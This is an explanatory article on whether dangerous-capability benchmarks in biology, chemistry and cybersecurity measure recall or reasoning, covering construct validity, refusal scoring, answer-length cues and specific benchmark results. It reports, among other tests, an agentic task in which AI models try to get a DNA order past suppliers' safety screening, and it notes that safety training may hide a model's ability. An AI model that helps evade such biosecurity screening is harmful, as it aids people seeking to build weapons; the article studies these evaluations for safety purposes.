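# Do dangerous-capability benchmarks measure reasoning or recall?

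## What does it mean for a dangerous-capability test to measure recall or reasoning?

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, called items, that evaluators use to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm. The usual subjects are biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many items are multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, while others require a written answer or several steps of work on a computer.

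A model can get an item right for different reasons. It may have stored the answer during training, or it may work the answer out from other things it stored. The item may also contain a shortcut, such as a correct option that is longer than the wrong ones, that lets a model choose correctly without knowing anything about the subject. All of these raise the score equally, but they imply very different things about how dangerous the model is.

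### How a score reaches a decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes two ways to test a model besides benchmarks in its taxonomy of biological safety tests. In a red-team exercise, experts question the model interactively, often acting out an attack, and adapt as they go. A controlled study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who use ordinary resources such as web search. The difference in their performance is the model's uplift. Benchmarks give less direct evidence than a controlled study, but they are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models. The Forum also sorts tests by subject matter, separating tests of scientific knowledge from tests of scientific reasoning, by which it means multi-step research work such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph. These labels describe only what the designers intended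 to test, so they don't show how a given model arrives at its answers.

Developers run many of these tests themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, links this practice to the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies publish the results in model reports, or system cards, and some government AI safety institutes also publish results. Outside evaluators run tests too. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio ran written benchmarks, tests of multi-step computer work and tests of refusal, and had its own virologists question the model. It calls the written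 benchmarks "knowledge" benchmarks and, in the same sentence, describes them as measuring both knowledge and reasoning.

Developers use test scores when deciding on safeguards. OpenAI's set of biorisk-knowledge questions has an indicative threshold of 80% for "High" capability, one level below the top of its scale. On 30 October 2026, the company released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, below the threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training might hide, which raised the score to 85.0%. With that adjustment, the model passed the "High" threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the classification. GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights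 (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), scored 63.3% before any adjustment. It refused 29.2% of the questions, compared with 9.4% for GPT-Rosalind-6. A raw score can therefore change by 15 points without any change in what the model has stored or can work out.

Developers do not rely on a single benchmark to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes tests of troubleshooting laboratory protocols and predicting protein function alongside the knowledge questions. Developers can also act without proof of danger. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 drew on benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials. The company could not rule out the level of uplift that its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards address, so it released the model with those safeguards in place. In July 2026 Anthropic applied the same protections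 to Claude Opus 5, which it treated as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. That distinction roughly matches the one between recall and reasoning, because facts about a known weapon exist somewhere in writing, while a novel weapon has to be worked out. The match is imperfect because making even a known weapon requires troubleshooting, and much of the know-how for that is rarely written down.

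### Recall, comprehension and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of three ways to reach a correct answer. Memorization is the ability to reproduce a sequence of tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) almost exactly as it appeared in training, and it typically works only when the wording changes little. The paper's example is a question asking for the name of the fallacy in which a lack of evidence is taken to prove a claim. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which a reader who has never seen the term can't derive from the question.

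Comprehension, in their sense, consists of factual associations that hold after paraphrase and small changes but involve no step-by-step search. For example, the question "Where might someone go who wants to be where the people are?" can be answered with "populated areas" because the words in the question and the answer are associated.

Reasoning is a search that connects the concepts in the question to those in the answer through a chain of intermediate concepts. Nwadike and colleagues write it as a series of states. The model produces s₁ = f₁(x) from the question x, then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on. It stops at the first step k where a test H(x, sₖ) equals 1, which means it has reached the goal. The model must choose each next step and decide when to stop based on what the earlier steps found, so a fixed recipe that runs the same way on every input does not count as reasoning, even if it has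 many steps.

These definitions are narrow, and a wider notion of recall is more useful for questions of risk because someone looking for a hazardous fact does not care whether the model gives it word for word. Recall here means answering from a fact or solution stored during training, with little or no further working. It includes memorization and cases of comprehension where one stored association is enough. Reasoning means reaching an answer by combining facts or steps that the model had not already stored together.

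A test could use the school experiment in which vinegar fizzes on baking soda to measure either recall or reasoning. A recall question might be which gas makes the bubbles, with oxygen, hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide as the options. A reasoning question might be what mass of gas forms, and which ingredient is left over, when a pupil adds 8.4 grams of baking soda to vinegar that contains 0.05 moles of acetic acid (a mole is the chemist's counting unit). Baking soda weighs 84 grams per mole, so the pupil has added 0.1 moles. The two substances react one to one, so the acid runs out first and half the baking soda remains. The reaction produces 0.05 moles of carbon dioxide, which at 44 grams per mole is 2.2 grams.

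The calculation requires at least four stored facts: the identity of the gas, the one-to-one ratio and two molar masses. A model that lacked any of them could fail however well it reasoned. A model can also store a worked solution. The figures above are the round ones a textbook would choose, and a model that had seen the exercise in training could produce "2.2 grams" without doing any arithmetic. With only 2.1 grams of baking soda, the soda would run out first and 1.1 grams of gas would form, so the stored answer would be wrong about both the amount of gas and which ingredient runs out first.

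A model can also fall between those extremes if it has never seen a particular exercise but has seen thousands like it. Nwadike and colleagues contrast a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. Answering the fourth question may still require a search, while answering the 10,001st can reduce to something they liken to muscle memory. If the test item itself was in the training data, which is the severe form of contamination, a test meant to measure reasoning can end up measuring memory. Recall and reasoning therefore form a range, and an item's place on it depends on the model's training as well as on the item. A single benchmark can include items from across that range. Nwadike and colleagues take examples of memorization, comprehension and reasoning from Humanity's Last Exam.

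### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained what testers should do when they cannot directly observe the quality they want to measure, such as anxiety or intelligence, and no outside measure of it is fully adequate. They called such a quality a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct the test is meant to measure.

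Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should give a different result. They then suppose that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to sustain. Each interpretation predicts a pattern of results, so the choice between them rests on the findings together rather than on any single correlation.

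Cronbach and Meehl cite a study of a data-interpretation test, which found that the test measured reasoning skill but also, strongly, a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true" regardless of the item. For a test of mechanical comprehension, they report that researchers could reject the idea that knowledge of particular topics, such as gears, contributed substantially to scores. They also insisted that validity comes in degrees. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, a tentative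 lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 36%, which puts the true figure between 36% and 84%.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of these ideas to AI. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A reasoning benchmark would lack discriminant validity if its scores tracked scores on a trivia quiz as closely as those on other reasoning benchmarks.

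Benchmark designers often skip such checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues single out background knowledge as hard to separate from reasoning, and they recommend testing the necessary knowledge on its own and adjusting the score for it. In the vinegar example, an evaluator would ask for the molar masses in separate items before blaming a wrong answer on poor reasoning. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the percentages may not hold for developers' private safety tests.

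### Two ways to misjudge the risk

McCaslin and colleagues want published evaluations to help governments and others avoid both too much and too little caution. Confusing recall with reasoning can lead to either. Evaluators overstate the risk if they treat a score that rests on recall as a sign of problem-solving skill, and they can miss the model's problem-solving skill if they test only recall.

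*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports results that could have led a careless reader to overestimate the model's progress in cybersecurity and underestimate it in biology. Nova Premier answered more cybersecurity questions correctly than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did no better on forty practical hacking puzzles. Someone who saw only the question-and-answer results might have concluded that its ability to attack systems had grown. In biology, Nova Premier scored 84% on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark that Krishna and colleagues use to measure recall of hazardous knowledge. That was only two points higher than Nova Pro, so a recall test alone would have missed the larger gain on questions about correcting a faulty laboratory procedure, where the score rose from 34% to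 48%.

Both comparisons are confounded. Safety filters stopped the model partway through at least one of the hacking puzzles, so the flat result may partly reflect blocked output rather than a lack of skill. A model already at 84% also has less room to improve than one at 34%. The gain on laboratory procedures could come from better recall of standard protocols.

Recall can also be dangerous, because a stored fact that is hard to find elsewhere could be useful to an attacker. But a recall score doesn't show that the model could solve a problem whose solution nobody has written down.

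### What each account predicts

A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way to it. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check intermediate steps as well as final answers, but they concede that the written steps may be a justification after the fact. Their test for this is to alter a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. Evaluators can distinguish recall from reasoning only through experiments like this, where the two explanations predict different results.

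If a model reproduces an item almost word for word, its score should fall when evaluators reorder or rewrite the options. If it has stored the underlying fact, it should cope with new wording and often with no options at all. If it relies on a shortcut, its score should drop towards guessing once the shortcut is removed. If it reasons, it should also answer correctly when the problem itself changes, as with the smaller amount of baking soda. On items that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, recall should fail wherever the answer depends on a new fact or a new combination of facts, while reasoning should hold up as long as the model has the older facts it needs. If the model is recalling, items should be harder when the fact is rarer in written text; if it is reasoning, difficulty should depend on the number and kind of steps. A model that recalls should do about as well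 on problems that take a skilled person hours as on those that take minutes, provided the solution is on record, and it should gain little from a longer chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before its answer). A model that reasons should fail more often as tasks get longer, and should write more before answering the harder ones.

Real test items seldom separate recall from reasoning this neatly. An obscure fact can take a person hours to find, so an item that takes people a long time may still be one that a model answers from memory. New questions also often depend on old facts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory OpenAI test that tries to avoid this last problem. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results from 2025 and 2026 that they had not yet made public, and the model estimates the probability that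 each experiment supports a given hypothesis. If the results were truly private, the model cannot have memorized them. It may well have memorized the results of similar experiments, though, and with only 21 results it is hard to tell skill from luck.

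## What do the biology, chemistry and cyber tests ask a model to do?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), one of the tests Amazon ran on its Nova models, is a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Academics and technical consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). They first set out how an attacker might use a language model in biology, cybersecurity or chemistry. They then wrote questions such an attacker might face along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

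Publishing a test built from truly dangerous facts would give attackers those facts, so the questions cover closely related material. A question might concern an earlier stage of the same research, a neighbouring topic or one component of a larger whole. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts screened every biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and outside lawyers helped the team check the set against United States export controls.

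Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. The team takes this as evidence that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more hazardous knowledge. But two models are a small sample, and both sets contain the same kind of question, so the similar scores are weak evidence about what a model could do with the facts.

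### How much of WMDP is recall?

Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions from a smaller version, and describes the benchmark as a measure of "hazardous-knowledge recall".

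That description fits the biology part well. Many of its questions come from open-access papers that were probably also in the models' training data. Li and colleagues concede that a model that has memorized the key concepts may do as well on a given question as one that understands them. They also say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order.

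An experiment in the same paper supports the recall interpretation. To try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues compared Zephyr-7B's internal activity under prompts that described it as a novice in a subject with its activity under prompts that described it as an expert. They then trained the model to shift towards the novice pattern whenever it processed hazardous text. Its score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

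The biology score therefore depends on subject knowledge that a model can lose while keeping most of its general ability. The questions may also require reasoning, since a model without the facts would fail questions that need both. The method was also imprecise, lowering the model's score on ordinary virology questions in MMLU from 52.4% to 22.9%.

The cybersecurity part is harder to describe as recall. Nearly half of its questions (1,090 of 2,225) fall into three categories that involve examining low-level machine instructions, program functions or recorded network traffic. Li and colleagues wrote questions of this kind to test whether a model can reason about code and interpret raw data. A model is unlikely to have stored the answer unless the sample, or one very like it, is well known. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology, 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity score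 may be low because those questions need more working out, but it could also be because they test rarer facts, or because the wrong options in the biology questions are easier to rule out. The three parts place quite different demands on a model, which is a good reason to report their scores separately rather than as an average.

### Finding the fault in an experiment

Other biology tests give the model a laboratory problem to fix. LAB-Bench (Laurent et al., 2024) covers research tasks in molecular biology, such as interpreting figures and troubleshooting procedures. Its ProtocolQA section is the best known among safety testers. In the version Krishna and colleagues used, each of the 108 questions contains a laboratory procedure with a single error, and the model has to supply the correction.

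A harmless equivalent would be a bread recipe that tells the baker to stir yeast into boiling water. A model could correct this by recalling the thousands of other recipes that specify warm water, or by combining the facts that yeast is alive and that boiling water kills living cells. Either method would earn the mark, but only a model that used the second could be relied on to fix a recipe unlike any in its training data.

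Nova 2.0 Lite shows the same split between recall and troubleshooting as Nova Premier. It and the older Nova 1.0 Pro both scored about 82% on the WMDP biology questions, but on ProtocolQA Nova 2.0 Lite scored 49% and Nova 1.0 Pro scored 34%. BioLP-bench asks for long written answers about eleven real laboratory procedures, which another language model grades. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 24% on it, and Nova 1.0 Pro scored 11%.

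As with Nova Premier, better recall of standard procedures could explain the gain. Krishna and colleagues also report Nova 2.0 Lite's best result across three levels of reasoning, which slightly favours the newer model.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a harder troubleshooting test. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, averaging nearly six years of research experience, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The test covers methods that researchers use every day, and SecureBio left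 out material it judged too hazardous.

SecureBio then gave each virologist questions on the methods they said they knew best, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest score it had measured at the time and higher than that of any expert who had taken the test. Smaller models score well below that, with Nova 2.0 Lite at 29%.

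SecureBio has since built related tests. The same version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on one about common molecular-biology methods and 64.7% on one about work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. It scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, which has 96 written-answer questions about rare expert knowledge. It ranked above the experts on all three tests, except for one expert on World Class Bio whose higher score came from answering two questions in their own field.

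Refusals make models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, and SecureBio based its score on the rest. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but the remaining questions may be easier if it refuses the most specialised ones. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI instead counted each refusal as a correct answer.

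### Does VCT measure tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people rarely write down. SecureBio designed VCT to test for it, and argues that laboratory work relies on what people learn in lab meetings and hallway conversations. If SecureBio is right, a high score on VCT is more worrying than one on WMDP, because lack of this know-how is one thing that might hold back an attacker who has read all the papers.

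The main evidence for the claim is that non-experts with a search engine could not find the answers, but they could have missed answers that were already written down. Suppose a loaf rises well and then collapses in the oven. The cause may be that the dough rose for too long before baking, which bakers have explained many times in books and online. A searcher who doesn't know the word "overproofed" might never find the explanation. A language model doesn't need the right search term, because training can link the description of the collapsed loaf directly to its cause. The model could then answer from recall, even though the question passed the search test.

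SecureBio explains its own results in much the same way. Each answer in VCT is one that a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that models have absorbed fragments of expertise scattered across papers, online forums and patents, and can reproduce what the experts as a group would say. No single virologist has read all of these sources, so know-how can be tacit for each person in the field and still be written down somewhere.

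This account allows for reasoning, as when a model connects a remark in a patent with a result in a paper that nobody had connected before. If the model finds its whole answer in one remembered forum post, it is recalling it. The questions also came from the writers' own experience, and most include an image, so few models are likely to have seen the exact case. A model has to at least match an unfamiliar description or picture to a known fault.

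The timing of the models' success suggests recall, or something close to it. According to SecureBio, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro released in February 2024 beat the median virologist. Models that write out long chains of thought did not appear until that autumn, so models first got ahead without long written reasoning. Such reasoning may have helped since then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked it, scored 33.6%, ten points below o3. But o3 was also a later model with different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from reasoning.

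The low expert scores also have more than one possible explanation. The knowledge may be very specialised. Virologists may also disagree with one another, in which case a high score partly measures how well a model predicts the opinions of the people who wrote the answer key. SecureBio was surprised by how poorly individual experts identified the consensus, and it found a few questions on which models consistently gave answers that differed from the key. As models outscore experts by wider margins, it becomes harder to tell whether the model or the key is wrong when they differ.

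The safest conclusion is that VCT measures access to hard-to-find practical expertise, which matters for risk whether or not anyone has written it down.

### Tasks with tools

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can carry out a piece of work, which written questions don't show. The model acts as an agent, so it can run programs, look at the results and try again before it submits an answer. There are three tasks. In the first, the agent designs pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In the second, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. The third tests whether the agent can get a DNA order past the safety checks that suppliers use. A program marks the results and gives partial credit.

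For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it attempted. Several models entirely refused the task about safety checks, but four refused little or nothing, so their scores are comparable across all three tasks.

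| Test taker | Designing DNA pieces | Getting past safety checks | Programming the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Liu and colleagues note that methods for designing the pieces and programming the robot are well documented, but there is no published procedure for getting past the checks. They conclude that models are good at applying established methods and weaker at solving new problems. The human scores give this some support. The experts found the safety-check and robot tasks about equally hard, yet three of the four models did worse on the safety-check task, which reliance on published methods would explain but general difficulty would not.

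The three tasks compared still differ in many ways, and Qwen3.5 got the same score on the documented robot task as on the undocumented one. Refusals also removed some of the strongest models from the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.78 on a task with no published solution is hard to explain by recall alone. The model must have combined known techniques in a way it is unlikely to have found ready-made.

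The human baseline is probably too low. Writing code helps on all three tasks, whereas a biologist designing DNA pieces would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect the experts would have done better with feedback between tasks. The models' lead over people is therefore less informative than the differences between tasks.

In a follow-up study, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real laboratory robot while a person passed any error messages back to the model. The most common errors were in the robot's command language, such as getting the exact name of a plate type wrong. The model usually fixed them after one message, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The model's mistakes were mostly failures of recall, which feedback helped it correct. Those programs would have failed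 a written test without feedback.

### Chemistry

The chemistry questions in WMDP cover the stages of an attack from beginning to end. The largest group (130 of 412) covers general facts about the substances. Others deal with making them (78), delivering them (65) and obtaining the starting materials (41), and smaller groups deal with purification, checking the product and avoiding detection. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on the chemistry questions, compared with 63% for Nova 1.0 Pro.

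Those eight points are hard to interpret because Krishna and colleagues had no chemistry equivalent of ProtocolQA or VCT to compare them with. Their only other chemistry test uses pictures of the structures of 105 chemicals, which experts had classed as dangerous, safe or contested. The model has to recognise the chemical, answer safe questions accurately and refuse dangerous ones. A higher score could mean that the model is better at chemistry or better at judging when to refuse.

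There are probably fewer chemistry tests partly because of who builds them and partly because safe questions are hard to write. SecureBio, which made VCT and ABC-Bench, works on preventing pandemics, so its tests are about biology. Li and colleagues found that a single chemistry topic could include questions with very different levels of hazard, which forced the writers to stay near the boundary. They also left chemistry out of their experiments on making models forget, because they doubted the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of useful ability.

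Li and colleagues note that an attacker working outside a regulated laboratory would struggle to buy materials and control reaction conditions. A written question can ask about these practical obstacles, but it can't show whether someone could overcome them. Evidence about chemical risk therefore comes largely from a few hundred multiple-choice questions, most of which a model can answer from stored facts.

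### Exam questions and working attacks

Most of the many cybersecurity question sets look like professional exams. For *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected 437 questions from websites where people share practice material for industry certificates. They removed duplicates and checked the answers by hand. Professionals typically need about 80% to pass such exams.

Leading models up to 2025 met that standard on 200 general networking questions from Cisco exams. They did much worse on specialised material. The best score on 141 questions about configuring one company's security products was 62.4%. On 53 questions about a formal standard for industrial control systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%. A later version, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored lower.

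That last result makes more sense if the score depends on which details of the standard each model happened to memorize than if it depends mainly on reasoning, which later models are generally better at. But with only 53 questions, a handful of answers could account for the difference. The sources of the questions are another weakness, because any question on a public website may have entered the models' training data along with its answer.

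Tests of threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods, involve more varied tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used several of these tests in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* to evaluate a small security model from Cisco. One of them, CTIBench, has 2,500 multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence. It also has 1,000 items on assigning a known software flaw to a category of weakness, 1,000 on estimating a flaw's severity, and 60 on identifying the techniques an attacker used. GPT-5 scored 81.9% on the multiple-choice questions and 57.8 out of 100 on identifying techniques, although the two tasks are scored differently.

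All of these tests end with a written answer. In a hands-on cyber challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text that proves it succeeded. Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85% on two knowledge tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 hands-on challenges, Krishna and colleagues report a 7.5% improvement over Nova 1.0 Pro, mostly on easy challenges. In one challenge, the model correctly identified the flaw in a program and the value it needed to change, but never produced a working attack. In several others, it made progress only with step-by-step guidance.

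Krishna and colleagues suggest that this pattern shows the model's abilities "naturally align" with education and defence. A simpler interpretation is that the model could explain attacks that it could not complete. A model can explain a flaw by drawing on textbook descriptions of similar flaws. To exploit the flaw, it must take a series of actions, each of which depends on how the system responded to the last, and one mistake can spoil the whole attempt. That is closer to reasoning defined as search, although a model can also fail because it handles its tools badly or doesn't know the right command.

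### Sorting questions by the thinking they need

Most tests mix recall with reasoning, so several groups have tried to label the individual questions. Yang and colleagues built CTI-Reasoning, a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions, to test "multi-hop security reasoning", which requires the model to connect several pieces of information. GPT-5 scored 64.3% on it, well below its score on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions.

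The other scores raise doubts about how much of the difficulty is reasoning. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, to write out its reasoning. It scored 41.1%, while an earlier version that answers directly scored 36.4%. Size made a bigger difference, with Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) scoring 33.5% and Llama-3.3 (70 billion) scoring 50.7%. Neither Llama model writes a long chain of thought by default. GPT-4.1, which also answers directly, scored 59.6%, almost twelve points more than o3-mini, a compact reasoning model.

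Larger models tend to store more facts, so these results suggest that knowledge matters a great deal even in a test named for reasoning. One missing fact can make a model fail, as in the vinegar problem. But larger models are usually also better at combining facts, so the results aren't conclusive.

Keppler and colleagues divided each question set into easy, medium and hard thirds, based on how many models answered each question correctly. They then used GPT-5 to describe what examples from each third had in common. The easy questions mostly tested single facts, such as what an acronym stands for. The medium questions required applying a principle to a situation. The hard questions required knowing the commands of one company's products, the wording of formal standards or fine operational details.

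Those descriptions turned out to be poor guides to difficulty. If they were right, the questions that need the most thought would be in the middle group and those with the most obscure facts would be in the hardest, as expected in a test of recall. Keppler and colleagues had GPT-5 use the descriptions to sort new questions into the three groups, and measured the results with an F1 score, which penalises both putting questions in the wrong group and missing questions that belong there. Random sorting would score 33.3%, and the best descriptions scored 39.0% on average. Descriptions that GPT-5 wrote without knowing which questions were hard scored 36.7%, so information about the models' mistakes added only about two points.

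Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, used expert labels on a larger scale. Experts had marked 1,861 questions in MedXpertQA, a medical test, as needing reasoning and 589 as needing knowledge. The researchers trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on most of these questions to tell the two kinds apart, then used it to classify the rest of a group of eleven biomedical benchmarks. Only 32.8% of all the questions were classified as reasoning-heavy, even though researchers often use these benchmarks to assess medical reasoning. The group did not include WMDP, LAB-Bench or VCT, so the percentage can't be applied to dangerous-capability tests.

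The classifier is about as reliable as a person, though neither is highly reliable. On 100 questions that Thapa and colleagues had held back, half of each kind, the classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time and a medical expert matched them 79% of the time. An expert also labelled 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA without seeing the classifier's answers, and the two agreed on 85%.

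Errors at this rate make the 32.8% quite uncertain. If the classifier mislabels 19% of each kind of question, as the held-back questions suggest, then it put many knowledge questions in the reasoning group, and the true share of reasoning questions is about 22%. The blind check suggests that the true share is instead higher than 32.8%. If 15% of the questions in each group are in the wrong one, more reasoning questions were labelled as knowledge than the reverse, because the knowledge group is larger, and the true share is about 38%. Both estimates assume that the errors are spread evenly, and in both, reasoning questions are a minority.

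A more serious problem is that the classifier may be responding to question length. Reasoning-heavy questions tend to be much longer, often because they describe a patient in detail. Thapa and colleagues found that a formula using only the word count reached 72% accuracy, where guessing would get 50% on an even mix. The full classifier reached 81%, a modest improvement on counting words.

Longer questions often need more reasoning, because they usually give more information to combine, but some need very little. A gardener might write a long paragraph about the soil, the weather and a shrub whose young leaves have turned yellow while their veins stay green. Those leaves are a textbook sign of iron deficiency, so a model could answer from that one association. The vinegar problem from the previous section is much shorter but needs several steps. Even an accurate label would describe the thinking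 that a person needs, which a model may be able to skip if its training included thousands of similar cases.

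## Do scores survive when the answer options are changed or removed?

Evaluators can also alter questions instead of labeling them, then see whether the model's score changes. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, because evaluators can hide or replace the options without writing a new test.

Consider a harmless item that asks why a cut apple turns brown. The options are (A) the sugar in the flesh hardens, (B) mould grows on the surface, (C) enzymes in the damaged cells react with oxygen from the air and form brown pigments, and (D) the water evaporates. An evaluator could use it in four ways:

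- Hide the question, show the model only the four options and ask it to choose. If a model scores well above 25% on a whole test this way, the options must carry information about the answers.
- Use no model at all and always pick the longest option, which here is C. The score shows how much that single cue is worth.
- Show the question without the options and measure how likely the model is to continue with each answer in turn. In this cloze format, the model can't compare the options with one another.
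- Replace C with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct choice. The model no longer sees the familiar answer and has to reject A, B and D.

### How far a blind rule gets on WMDP

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. They needed a score that reflected knowledge because they were testing whether a model stays ignorant of hazardous biology if developers leave it out of the training data. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier reported 42%. The counts may differ in how they measure length or settle ties. The cue probably comes from careful writing, since a correct answer often needs qualifications that a wrong one doesn't. Li and colleagues had experts check every question, but a reviewer checking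 facts can easily miss a pattern in the lengths.

A correction for guessing shows how much apparent knowledge this rule produces. If a test taker knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options on the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75. A score of 0.46 gives k = 0.21 / 0.75 = 0.28. A person who knows no biology and follows the rule therefore scores as well as someone who knows 28% of the answers and guesses the others.

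Current models score far above the rule of always picking the longest option. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results between 78.1% and 86.4% for four models on the same questions. Even if the best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, answered correctly every time the longest option was right, it would still have needed to get about three quarters of the remaining questions right to reach 86.4%. Length can't explain that, although other cues might. The problem is worse for weak models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models only until they reached about 50% on this test, four points above the rule.

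The biology questions contain cues besides length. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* also reports that options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are correct most of the time. The researchers gave Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, each question with its four options in all 24 orders. It answered 172 questions correctly in every order. When they showed it only the options, it still chose correctly in all 24 orders on 39 of those 172, and in at least 20 orders on 72. Shuffling the options can expose a model that has memorized the letter of the answer, but it doesn't remove these cues because it doesn't change the length or wording of the options.

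### Hiding the question

O'Brien and colleagues ran the options-only test on three larger models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 scored highest even though its reported training cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. This suggests that its score did not come from remembering the test itself.

All three models guessed correctly on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If their guesses had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so the models were mostly responding to the same features. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and named the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

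Judging by the reported scores, the three models would get 34%, 29% and 27% on these 868 questions if they saw only the options, which is close to chance. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the screening removed only questions that all three had guessed correctly. Another model might find cues that these three missed.

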